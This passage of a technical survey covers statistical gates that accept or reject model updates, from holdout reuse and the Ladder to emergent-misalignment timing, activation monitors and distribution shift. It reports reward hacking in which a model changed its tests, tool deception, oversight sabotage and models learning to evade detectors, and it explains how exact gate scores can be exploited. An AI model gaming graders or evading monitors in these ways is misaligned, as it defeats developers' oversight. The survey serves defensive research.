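| Up to 100 pass-or-fail tests, ending at the fifth acceptance | 79 million | 3.3 points |
| 100 pass-or-fail tests | about 10³⁰ | 6.0 points |
| 100 tests with exact scores | about 10³⁹⁶ | 21 points |

Nakkiran and Błasiok use the simpler limit $N \leq s^k$, which gives 3.6 points instead of 3.3. The same count applies to a gate that accepts nearly everything, as long as the run stops after a few rejections. These figures are for the score of one model, and they double if the gate measures the difference between two models, which can range from −1 to 1.

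Reusing the set is still better than dividing it up. If developers split the 10,000 questions into 100 separate sets of 100, each test uses fresh data, but the uncertainty for the whole run is 19.5 points. They can also use the formula to decide when to replace the set. If they can tolerate an uncertainty of three points, 10,000 questions are enough for 21 pass-or-fail decisions.

### Why exact scores reveal more

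A score on 10,000 right-or-wrong questions has 10,001 possible values, so each test can lead to 10,001 different next rounds instead of two. This is why the last row of the table is so much worse. With exact scores, the counting argument gives no better guarantee than splitting the set.

A proposer that sees exact scores can use them to raise its score without any skill. Suppose it answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, and submits 99 such sets of answers. Each set scores close to 50%, some slightly above and some slightly below. The proposer reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote on each question. The vote will score about 53% on this gate set, or about 60% if the proposer uses 999 sets of answers, but it will still score about 50% on new questions.

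Nakkiran and Błasiok give a similar example in which a researcher measures how strongly many unrelated variables correlate with an outcome, then combines them into a predictor that appears to work. In both examples, each result looks like a failure, but knowing the exact values makes it possible to build a combination that falsely appears to succeed. A gate that only reports whether a score exceeds 52% would almost certainly reject all 99 sets of coin tosses, and the proposer would not know which ones to reverse.

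Nakkiran and Błasiok therefore recommend releasing only whether an update was accepted. Developers can measure the size of an accepted gain on another held-out set. Zhang and Li's self-editing system instead passes exact gate scores on to later rounds.

### The reusable holdout

Developers sometimes need evaluation scores as well as decisions to accept or reject an update, for example to compare training methods. Thresholdout, an algorithm designed by Dwork and colleagues, can provide many such scores from one held-out set. It compares results on the held-out set with results on a second dataset that developers may use freely. For a large model, the second dataset should be development data, because the model may have memorised its training data.

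Developers choose a threshold, such as one percentage point, and a budget $B$. For each measurement they request, such as a candidate's accuracy, Thresholdout takes these steps:

1. It calculates the average on both datasets.
2. It adds a small random amount to the threshold and checks whether the two averages differ by more than that.
3. If they do not, it returns the average from the development data. The developers learn only that the two results are close.
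4. If they do, it returns the held-out average with random noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, meaning that replacing any one held-out example would barely change the probability of any sequence of answers. The developers therefore learn little about individual examples, and a proposer that sees only these answers cannot fit a candidate closely to those examples. The number of measurements can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number that overfit the development data grows no faster than the square of that size.

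This guarantee requires a lot of data in realistic cases. Suppose a run makes 100 measurements with a budget of five and a tolerated error of five percentage points. With the noise settings in their main theorem, Dwork and colleagues' formula requires about 3.5 million examples to keep the error probability of a single measurement at 5%, partly because the constants in the proof are loose. By the counting argument, 100 pass-or-fail tests with the same tolerance require only about 14,500 examples, or about 4,200 if the run ends at the fifth acceptance. For an update gate, which only has to accept or reject, releasing less information is simpler and takes less data than adding noise.

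### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, worked on the same problem for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit models repeatedly and a public leaderboard shows their scores on held-out data. Their algorithm shows an entrant a new score only when it is clearly better than that entrant's previous best:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as one point.
2. The Ladder scores each new submission on the held-out data.
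3. If the score beats the displayed best by more than one step, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest step and displays it.
4. Otherwise, the display stays the same.

If the best score displayed is 70%, a submission that scores 68% or 70.8% leaves it at 70%, and one that scores 71.4% raises it to 71%. The coin-tossing strategy fails here because scores that differ only by chance do not change the displayed score.

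An update gate can use the Ladder's rule, with the incumbent's score as the displayed best and the step size as the minimum gain. Of the four edits that Zhang and Li's system accepted, only the first gained more than one point, so a Ladder with a one-point step size would have made that gate much stricter.

The Ladder reveals little information about the held-out set but still needs a large one for precise results. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the required number of examples grows with the inverse cube of the tolerated error, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. The required number also grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant controls. In a training programme, several automated proposers that share their results would be like several accounts, so developers should count all the proposers' tests together.

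### How much overfitting occurs in practice

The bounds describe the worst case, and reusing public benchmarks has caused less overfitting than they allow. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) closely followed the original procedures to build new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on one and by 11 to 14 on the other. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and those with the best original scores generally lost the least. If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old test images, later improvements should have largely disappeared on the new ones. Accuracy more likely fell because the new images were slightly harder.

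In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final leaderboards in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting from repeated submissions.

These results are reassuring for gates that test broad skills on thousands of examples, but less so for gates that measure rare harms on a few hundred prompts, or when an automated proposer studies every failure. Recent systems of this kind have shown larger problems. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with 200 validation examples, for instance, almost half of the updates the greedy gate accepted brought no gain on the test set. Some of these errors would have occurred even with fresh examples, because a greedy gate accepts any update whose score improves by luck.

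### A correction for reused examples

The TRUST gate from Gao and colleagues requires stronger evidence when it reuses examples. In each round, it draws tasks at random from a fixed pool, without repeating any within the round. Before each draw, it calculates $\zeta$, the probability that the next task appeared in an earlier round.

The gate rescales the difference between candidate and incumbent to run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for a tie. With their ten-point margin, an unacceptable candidate averages at most 0.45 on fresh tasks. TRUST bets that the candidate will do better than

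$$u = 0.45 + \zeta\beta$$

where $\beta$ is the assumed effect of reuse. Gao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 in their main experiments. Once every task has appeared before, the candidate therefore has to beat 0.46, which is equivalent to a loss of eight points instead of ten.

For the error guarantee to hold, an unacceptable candidate must average at most $0.45 + \beta$ on reused tasks, given everything that has happened so far. Gao and colleagues give no way to estimate $\beta$ from data. They note that $\beta$ should depend on what the proposer learns, since a list of failed tasks reveals more than a summary of common errors. If the proposer memorised the validation answers, its unacceptable candidates could exceed this bound for any small $\beta$.

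Apart from the proposer, the condition is also hard to meet because it must hold at every draw, and the history includes the reused tasks. Suppose a round has drawn every task in the pool but one, which a generally bad candidate always solves and the incumbent always fails. The expected rescaled score on the last draw is then 1, far above 0.46. So the correction is better understood as a sensible adjustment than as proof that the error rate stays within its limit.

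Gao and colleagues varied $\beta$ for one combination of model and benchmark. Without a correction, 23.33% of accepted updates brought no gain. This share fell to 10% with $\beta = 0.01$ and to zero with $\beta = 0.03$. The average improvement in the final score was 10.97 points without the correction and 11.58 with $\beta = 0.01$. The standard error of the 10% figure is as large as the figure. A higher $\beta$ also makes the gate stricter for every candidate, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of correcting for reuse from the effect of a higher threshold.

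### The Two-Gate theorem

The counting argument limits what the proposer can learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, instead limit which models it can propose. Their rule accepts a candidate only if it improves on the validation set by a sufficient margin and belongs to a family of models that the developers chose before seeing that set.

Let $L_{\text{cand}}$ and $L_{\text{inc}}$ be the true average losses of the candidate and the incumbent, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let a hat mark the loss measured on the validation set. The validation condition is

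$$\widehat L_{\text{inc}} - \widehat L_{\text{cand}} \geq \tau + 2\varepsilon_V$$

Here $\tau$ is the improvement that developers want to guarantee. The uncertainty $\varepsilon_V$ has to be large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta_V$, the measured loss of every model in the family is within $\varepsilon_V$ of its true loss. When that holds,

$$L_{\text{inc}} - L_{\text{cand}} \geq (\widehat L_{\text{inc}} - \varepsilon_V) - (\widehat L_{\text{cand}} + \varepsilon_V) \geq \tau$$

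Every accepted update lowers the true loss by at least $\tau$. The held-out set can be reused without limit because the uncertainty covers all models in the family at once, regardless of how the proposer picks among them or how much it has learned from earlier tests. The number of acceptances, however, is limited. If the loss starts at 0.30, the best model in the family has a loss of 0.10, and $\tau$ is 0.01, the gate can accept at most 20 updates.

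Developers must not use the validation set to choose the family, the uncertainty or the margin. An appendix to the paper also calls for fresh data or another safeguard if validation results influence the proposed edits. The proof holds without this as long as the family and thresholds stay fixed, but it does require that the system cannot weaken its own gate, a condition Wang and colleagues call gate integrity.

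The size of $\varepsilon_V$ depends on the family's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. This is the largest number of examples for which the family contains a model to match every possible assignment of yes-or-no labels. If it is at most $K$, and the validation set contains $n_v$ examples, $\varepsilon_V$ is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta_V)}{n_v}}$$

This number is useless for large neural networks. The VC dimension of common network families is at least roughly as large as the number of weights. With seven billion weights and 10,000 examples, the expression is about 840, but the loss cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 70 trillion examples. The exact constant in front of the expression would not change this conclusion.

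The capacity condition also has no effect in ordinary training, which changes a network's weights but not its architecture. Every candidate belongs to the same family, so none can fail the condition. It matters more for systems that can add layers, memory or tools to themselves. Wang and colleagues prove that if such changes can increase the capacity of the reachable models without limit, no guarantee can hold for every possible distribution of data. Limiting the capacity of each new architecture separately does not prevent this, because many small families can together form a very flexible one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large networks often perform much better than such worst-case theory predicts, and that how to measure capacity reliably in real systems is an open problem.

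Limiting the family of candidate models gives a useful bound when the family is small. If developers prepare 1,000 possible adapters before looking at the gate set, the uncertainty with 10,000 questions is 2.2 points, even if they test the adapters repeatedly and see every exact score. For open-ended training of a large network, it is more practical to limit the information that the gate reveals, because the 6.0-point uncertainty for 100 pass-or-fail tests does not depend on the number of weights.

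### Selecting with a detector and training against it

Developers who have a detector for a property they cannot measure directly, such as whether a model is deceptive, can use it as a gate or include its score in the reward or loss. In a 2025 LessWrong post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, Matt MacDermott argued that developers should distinguish between these uses.

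Suppose that 20% of candidates are bad, and the detector passes 20% of bad candidates and 95% of good ones. Of 100 candidates, 4 bad ones and 76 good ones pass, so 5% of those accepted are bad. If the developers discard a rejected candidate and make another independently, they pass 80% of candidates and reject 20%. The probability that the first candidate to pass is bad is

$$0.04 + 0.20 \times 0.04 + 0.20^2 \times 0.04 + \dots = \frac{0.04}{1-0.20} = 5\%$$

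Trying again uses more compute but does not make the accepted models worse, unless the candidates' quality has a shared cause. Suppose instead that 20% of training methods produce only bad models and the rest produce only good ones. If developers repeat the same method until a model passes, every method eventually produces one that does, and 20% of accepted models are bad. With at most three attempts per method, about 11% are bad. After a rejection, developers should therefore look for the cause instead of just changing the random seed.

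A proposer that learns from the gate can also raise the figure, either by making bad candidates harder to detect or by producing more of them:

| Candidates | Share that are bad | Bad ones that pass | Accepted models that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the gate | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Bad ones harder to detect | 20% | 60% | 14% |
| Bad ones look like good ones | 20% | 95% | 20% |
| Bad ones more common | 50% | 20% | 17% |

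Training against the detector makes such learning much more likely. A model can improve its detector score by becoming better or by hiding the signs the detector uses, and gradient descent favors whichever lowers the loss more easily. Training against the detector also provides far more information than a gate does. A run of 10,000 steps can use the detector's score thousands of times, and if the detector is a neural network, a gradient through it shows how to change every weight in the model to improve that score. A hundred gate decisions provide at most 100 bits.

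Selection still puts some pressure on the model when each accepted candidate becomes the starting point for the next, even if the proposer never sees a result. Updates that make a bad tendency harder to detect are more likely to pass, and later updates can build on them. Choosing the best of several candidates increases this pressure. With eight candidates and the option of rejecting them all, each round has nine possible outcomes and can reveal about 3.2 bits, compared with one bit when a single candidate is accepted or rejected.

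Developers can train against one detector and keep another for the gate. This helps only to the extent that the detectors rely on different signs. If both look for the same suspicious phrases, a model that learns to avoid those phrases in training will also pass the gate.

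## Whether harmful drift shows up early enough to be stopped

A gate can stop harmful drift only after the held-out evaluation detects it. Detection delay is the amount of training between the start of the drift and the first rejection, and any harmful updates the gate accepts in that time become part of the incumbent model. The gate can also keep useful learning without the drift only if the learning came first. If a model picks up a skill and a harmful tendency in the same steps, the gate has to keep both or discard both.

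The spacing of the checks affects both how long harmful drift continues before the gate detects it and how much harmless training is lost when the gate undoes it. Suppose harmful answers start to become more common at step 300, and the gate checks every 200 steps. If it detects the change at step 400, the drift has lasted 100 steps, and returning to step 200 also discards the 100 steps of harmless training before the drift began.

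### Emergent misalignment

Language models can drift in areas that their training data don't cover. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model learned to write such code, but it also began to express a wish to harm or control people in answers to unrelated questions. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that narrow training makes a model's answers harmful across many subjects.

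In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after training GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens that character along with its other habits. They looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many features. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

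A gate therefore has to test more than the training task, and even a standard safety test, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests, can miss the change. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment and compared the result with a copy trained on secure code. The insecure-code version refused 98.1% of harmful requests and the secure-code version refused 99.0%, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was 63.5% for the insecure-code version and 83.0% for the other.

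### Stopping before the misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein also studied the order in which skill and misalignment appear. They fine-tuned 12 open models from four families, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They trained each model with two random seeds and made a matching run on secure code for comparison. One model lacked results for its second seed, which left 23 comparisons. Training used LoRA adapters and lasted about 40 steps. The paper gives the checkpoint spacing as five steps, but most of the steps in its results, such as 8, 12 and 28, fit a spacing of four.

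The alignment test has 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, including deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. One begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship when it had been trained on secure code, and about threatening the person with a gun and then shooting when it had been trained on insecure code. Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each model's 720 completions from 0 to 10. A run counted as misaligned if the insecure-code model scored significantly lower than its secure-code counterpart.

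Seven of the 23 comparisons met this definition. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so with both seeds. For each of the seven, Schreiber and Goldstein found the latest checkpoint without a significant difference and calculated how much of the task the model had learned by then:

$$\text{task progress} = \frac{S_{\text{start}} - S_{\text{checkpoint}}}{S_{\text{start}} - S_{\text{end}}}$$

$S$ is a code-security score on held-out examples, and it falls as the model learns to write insecure code. The table also shows the results of a similar search with TruthfulQA.

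| Model and seed | Last safe step, alignment test | Task learned by then | Last safe step, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 100 | 8 | 93.3% | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 200 | 8 | 100% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, 200 | 36 | 98.5% | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B, 100 | 24 | 96.6% | No significant decline |
| Qwen3-235B, 200 | 12 | 75.1% | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, 200 | 32 | 100% | No significant decline |
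| Llama-3.1-70B, 200 | 28 | 87.2% | 32 |

On average, 93% of task learning came before the misalignment. In five of the seven cases, stopping early avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of task performance. In the other two, it would have given up about a quarter of the task learning in one case and an eighth in the other.

However, the result depends on which test is used. The DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run passed the alignment test until step 36, but its truthfulness had declined after step 3, when it had learned only 6% of the task. A gate that required a run to pass both tests would have kept at least 90% of the task in four of the seven cases.

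Gating also depends on frequent checks. A gate that checked every ten steps would probably have rejected both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs at its first check and returned to the untrained model, losing everything the models had learned by step 8.

Schreiber and Goldstein chose the safe checkpoints after training, by searching backwards from the end of each run. They used the same alignment test to choose a checkpoint and to report success, with no audit set to confirm the choice. Finding no significant difference is also weak evidence of safety. At the end of training, the other DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run scored 1.34 points below its secure-code counterpart but did not count as misaligned, because the difference was not statistically significant. A Qwen3-235B run with a smaller gap of 1.02 points did count. A non-inferiority test would have required evidence that the gap was small.

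Another limitation is that the task in these experiments, writing insecure code, is itself harmful. The experiments measure whether a model learns this task before it becomes harmful elsewhere. They do not show that a model trained on a useful skill, such as mathematics, would learn that skill before becoming harmful if a few bad examples had contaminated the training data.

### When the harm is close to the task

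Early stopping worked much less well when Schreiber and Goldstein trained the 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned on the alignment test, which includes questions about human safety. One had no safe checkpoint, and the other 11 had their last safe checkpoint between steps 1 and 4. By then, those 11 had made an average of 38.6% of their progress, this time measured by the fall in training loss, and none had reached 90%. A gate that protected alignment would have blocked most of the learning in these models.

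Truthfulness was easier to preserve. It declined in seven of the 12 models, and four of those seven had a safe checkpoint with at least 90% of the progress. These four could have learned to give bad medical advice without becoming less truthful on other subjects, but they would still have failed a gate that used the alignment test.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples and found that some measures changed earlier than others. As the share of insecure code rose, scores on a test for code vulnerabilities exceeded their baseline before scores on tests of broader misbehaviour did. Their main misalignment test, which uses 44 questions, detected misalignment only when 75% of the code was insecure, whereas 25% incorrect examples were enough with health advice. In both cases, the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5% incorrect examples,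 when the main test still showed no misalignment.

These models differ in their training data, not in how long they trained, so the results do not show which test would react first within a single run. They still suggest adding tests close to the training task, because those tests reacted to smaller amounts of bad data.

A general quality check can sometimes be enough to stop harmful drift. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on answers and code written by people, including ordinary correct examples, some models became both incoherent and mildly misaligned after only five to ten steps. Among checkpoints that stayed below the researchers' limits on incoherent answers, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. A gate with the same limits would have stopped this kind of drift without a test for malice. It would not have stopped most of the models trained on bad advice, because they remained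 coherent.

### Reading internal activity at each checkpoint

Frequent behavioural tests are expensive. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a detector that uses the model's internal activity instead. It works in three stages:

1. Before training, the researchers give the model instructions that express a trait, such as honesty, and instructions that express its opposite. The difference in average activity defines a direction for that trait. They do this for seven traits, including harmlessness and power-seeking.
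2. At each checkpoint, the model reads 115 neutral prompts without answering them. The detector measures how far its average activity has moved along each direction.
3. A statistical model, which the researchers have fitted to earlier training runs, converts the seven movements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. A prediction above 6% raises an alarm.

The movement along the direction $d_j$ for trait $j$ at checkpoint $k$ is

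$$\Delta s_j^{(k)} = \left(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\right)\cdot d_j$$

where $\bar h^{(k)}$ is the average activity at that checkpoint and $\bar h^{(0)}$ is the average before training. The detector uses all seven numbers because harmless training also moves a model. In one comparison, a Llama model trained on sensible sports advice moved 72% as far as the same model trained on dangerous advice, but it remained below the 6% limit on misaligned answers.

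Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the detector on four datasets and tested it on three others, using 468 checkpoints from 36 fine-tuning runs of four models with seven to nine billion parameters. A behavioural test classed 217 of the checkpoints as dangerous. The detector missed four of these (1.8%) and raised false alarms at five of the other 251 (2.0%). A detector based on training loss missed 47%, so a gate that monitors only the loss would be a poor safeguard.

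The detector gave little advance warning. In the 24 test runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behavioural test crossed its threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, with checkpoints ten steps apart. The detector's main benefit is therefore that it takes fewer resources to run, so developers can check more often and run the full behavioural test when it raises an alarm. All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so the extra tests would have been worthwhile.

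A calibrated detector also works best on training similar to the runs used to calibrate it:

- Without any harmful-advice datasets or the dangerous sports advice in its calibration data, it missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints.
- On the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the standard detector missed every dangerous checkpoint until the researchers calibrated it on that model. It then missed 16.4%.
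- When training changed all the weights instead of adding LoRA adapters, the detector missed about 22%.

Detection delay is a particular concern when training changes all the weights. The model's internal changes levelled off within ten steps under this kind of training, compared with about 60 for LoRA. On an evaluation schedule that works for LoRA, the first check could come too late for full fine-tuning.

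### Five answers out of 72

The result of a small gate can depend heavily on individual answers, as in the behavioural test that Nghiem and colleagues used. The model answers 72 questions once each, and GPT-4o grades the answers. The test leaves out refusals, incoherent text and unrelated code. A checkpoint counts as dangerous if more than 6% of the remaining answers are misaligned.

With all 72 answers included, a checkpoint passes with four misaligned answers (5.6%) and fails with five (6.9%). If the test excludes six harmless answers as incoherent, the checkpoint fails with only four misaligned answers, because 4 out of 66 is 6.1%. A change in coherence can therefore reverse the decision even if the model gives no more misaligned answers.

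The table shows how often a gate with this rule would reject models with different true rates, assuming all 72 answers count and are independent.

| True rate of misaligned answers | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|
| 3% | 7% |
| 6% | 44% |
| 8% | 69% |
| 10% | 86% |

A model with a true rate of 8% would pass almost a third of the time. Repeated checks make such a model likely to fail eventually, but they also make false alarms more likely. If a model stays at 3% throughout a run with 12 checks, the gate has about a 56% chance of rejecting it at least once.

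A gate that required 95% confidence that the rate of misaligned answers was below 6% could accept a checkpoint only if none of its 72 answers were misaligned. A model with a true rate of 1.4% (an average of one misaligned answer in 72) would fail this gate 63% of the time.

This noise also affects the measured lead time. One answer can change which checkpoint counts as a run's first dangerous one, so some of the early and late alarms may be due to grading noise. The detector's accuracy is more reliable, because many dangerous checkpoints were far above the threshold. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the first in all 36 test runs on whether the final model was dangerous.

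### Drift that raises the reward

The clearest timing results come from supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to copy example answers. Misalignment can take longer to appear in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues compared the training curves of one supervised run and one reinforcement-learning run, and found that misalignment appeared after substantially fewer steps in the supervised run. Their supervised experiments used GPT-4o and their reinforcement-learning ones used o3-mini, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

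Researchers rewarded o3-mini for producing insecure code or incorrect advice. In most of these runs, the model eventually earned close to the maximum reward, and misalignment increased as training progressed. A gate that accepted every increase in reward would not have stopped this drift.

Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, creates the same problem even when no one deliberately rewards bad answers. Wang and colleagues trained a model from the o3-mini family on programming tasks with a grader that didn't detect when the model changed the tests for its own code. By the end of training, the model was cheating about 80% of the time. A copy trained with a stricter grader almost never cheated.

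The cheating model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, so a gate with that test alone would have accepted it. More specific tests revealed the change:

- **Tool deception** increased during training. In this test, the model receives questions that require a tool it does not have, and the researchers count how often it confidently gives an answer anyway. The rate fell in the copy with the stricter grader.
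- **Oversight sabotage** also increased. This test gives the model a chance to remove safety checks to make a program more efficient.

A separate version of GPT-4o, trained on examples of cheating, also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature became more active. This suggests that internal activity could reveal a problem the main test misses. However, this is only one experiment, and the feature was less active than in models trained on bad advice.

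A gate detects sudden drift more easily than gradual drift, provided that it measures the right behaviour. Suppose a model learns an exploit between two checks, and its rate of deceptive answers jumps from 2% to 30%. Even a small gate that samples 72 answers will then get about 22 deceptive ones and almost certainly reject the update. But if the gate uses the same flawed grader as training, it will score even a large jump as an improvement. Developers therefore need a stricter grader for the gate than for the reward.

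### From choosing checkpoints to gating training

None of these misalignment experiments gated training. Schreiber and Goldstein chose checkpoints after the runs finished, and Nghiem and colleagues only compared alarms with behavioural results. Wang and colleagues selected some checkpoints by their coherence. The gates described earlier that did control weight updates, such as those of Hoy and Celik or Zhang and Li, measured forgotten facts or mathematical ability instead of harmful answers.

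Choosing a checkpoint after training is easier than gating updates during it. A backward search can ignore an early false alarm if a later checkpoint passes, but a gating decision at step 12 has to be made before the result at step 16 is available. Gating also affects later training, because a second attempt from the last accepted checkpoint may drift in the same way. A direct experiment would train gated and ungated models from the same starting point with the same total compute, then compare their skill and harm on an audit set.

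Such an experiment could also test whether a second attempt with a lower learning rate helps. OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not give Schreiber and Goldstein intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so they trained it with a learning rate of 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the gap in alignment scores shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, which is still too large to pass a gate with a margin of half a point.

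Training on good examples can repair some of the damage if a gate triggers too late. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1% within 35 small steps. But on their broader set of tests, some harmful behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps, so restoring an earlier checkpoint is more reliable.

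## What a pass says about situations that were not tested

All the guarantees described so far apply to questions drawn in the same way as the gate set. A valid test limits one score of one frozen model on one source of questions. Let $P$ be the distribution that supplies the test prompts, $\theta$ the candidate's weights, and $R_P(\theta)$ its true rate of harmful answers on prompts from $P$. A gate that tries to keep this rate at or below $r$ guarantees only that

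$$\Pr\big(\text{the gate accepts } \theta \text{ and } R_P(\theta) > r\big) \leq \alpha$$

The guarantee does not cover the prompts users send, because they come from some other distribution $Q$, which does not appear in the formula. It also does not cover changes to the model's tools, standing instructions or conversation length, unless the test included them.

### Two models with the same score

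A score on $P$ cannot guarantee a limit on harm under every possible $Q$. For example, suppose all test prompts are single questions. Model A is always safe. Model B gives the same answers as A to single questions, but gives a harmful answer whenever a conversation runs past 50 messages. Both models get the same score on every gate set drawn from $P$, however large, so no rule based on these scores can accept A and reject B. If 10% of conversations in real use run past 50 messages, B gives harmful answers in at least 10% of conversations.

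Adding a few long conversations to the test may not help. If one prompt in a million triggers the difference, a random gate set of 10,000 prompts has a 1% chance of including one.

The construction shows what a test cannot rule out, but trained models are usually more regular. For example, when Recht and colleagues tested image classifiers on new images, the classifiers' ranking by accuracy stayed nearly the same. Developers cannot always rely on this regularity, because narrow training can also change a model's answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

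### Limiting the shift

To say anything about $Q$, developers need an assumption that connects it to $P$. One option is to limit the share of use that is new. If at most a share $\varepsilon$ of prompts comes from untested situations and the rest follow $P$, then

$$R_Q(\theta) \leq (1-\varepsilon)\,R_P(\theta) + \varepsilon$$

If a model answers 2% of prompts from the test distribution harmfully, and 5% of the prompts it receives in use come from new situations, its overall harmful-answer rate is at most 6.9%. Five percentage points of this limit come from assuming that the model answers every new prompt harmfully.

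Another option is to assume a limit on how much more common any kind of prompt is in use than in the test. If no kind is more than twice as common, the rate of harmful answers in use is at most double the rate in the test. But the assumption fails if users send a kind of prompt that never occurs in the test.

Suppose that people who write in a certain language account for 1% of the test prompts but 20% of real use. The incumbent model is equally safe for all users. The candidate is slightly safer for most users but much less safe for this group.

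| | Share of test | Share of use | Incumbent's harmful answers | Candidate's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other users | 99% | 80% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| The language group | 1% | 20% | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| **Average in the test** | | | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| **Average in use** | | | 2.0% | 5.2% |

A gate that compares the test averages would probably accept the candidate, even though deploying it would more than double the rate of harmful answers. A larger gate set would only measure the misleading 1.7% more precisely.

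If developers know both sets of shares, they can correct the average with importance weighting, applied here to prompts instead of a policy's actions:

$$\widehat R_Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Q(x_i)}{P(x_i)}\,h_i$$

where $h_i$ is 1 if the answer to prompt $x_i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. Each prompt from the language group gets a weight of 20, and every other prompt gets about 0.81. With 10,000 prompts, the candidate gives about 20 harmful answers to the group and 149 to everyone else, so the weighted rate is the correct 5.2%.

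This estimate depends heavily on the 100 prompts from the group. Its 95% margin is about 1.6 points either way, the same as for about 760 prompts drawn from real use. If 2,000 of the 10,000 prompts came from the group, the margin would shrink to about 0.4 points. If the test contained no prompts from the group, weighting could not correct the estimate.

Developers who do not know what share of future prompts each group will make up can test each group separately and require every group to meet the limit. Any mixture of the groups will then meet it too, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates. This worst-group test would reject the candidate in the example. It is reliable only if the prompts within each group stay similar to those tested, and it does not cover groups that nobody thought to include.

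Worst-group testing also needs many prompts. Ruling out a harmful-answer rate above 2% in a group, with 95% confidence, takes about 150 answers, none of them harmful. With ten groups, a good candidate that gives harmful answers to just 0.1% of prompts in each group would pass all ten tests only 22% of the time. With larger samples, the gate could allow an occasional harmful answer and would reject fewer good candidates.

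### Testing predicted performance

Conditions can also change steadily over time. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) presents SPIN, a reinforcement-learning gate designed for this case. It extends the Seldonian method by testing a policy's predicted future performance instead of its past average.

Suppose a candidate's score would have fallen from 80 to 60 over a 100-episode record, while the incumbent's would have stayed at 65. The candidate's average is 70, so an ordinary gate might accept it, even though by the end of the record it is worse than the incumbent and its score is still falling.

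SPIN takes these steps:

1. It divides the past episodes into a search set and a test set.
2. It uses the search set to find the policy with the highest lower bound on predicted performance.
3. It applies importance weighting to the test set to estimate how the candidate and the incumbent would each have performed in past episodes.
4. It fits a curve to each series of estimates and extends it to a future episode.
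5. It accepts the candidate only if the lower bound on its prediction exceeds the upper bound on the incumbent's. Each bound gets half the permitted error rate.

To calculate the bounds, SPIN measures how far each past estimate lies from the fitted curve. It flips the signs of these errors at random, fits the curve again and repeats this many times to see how much the prediction varies. This method, called the wild bootstrap, allows for some episodes being noisier than others.

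The prediction needs strong assumptions. If the environment can change arbitrarily, past data say nothing about future performance. Chandak and colleagues first considered limiting how much the environment changes between episodes. They proved that a policy's expected total reward then changes by at most

$$L = \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R$$

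per episode. Here $\varepsilon_P$ limits the change in the probabilities of what happens after an action, $\varepsilon_R$ limits the change in average rewards, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or penalty per step, and $\gamma$ is the weight of future rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and both changes limited to 0.001, $L$ is 10. Total reward can range only from −100 to 100, so after 20 episodes the bound excludes nothing.

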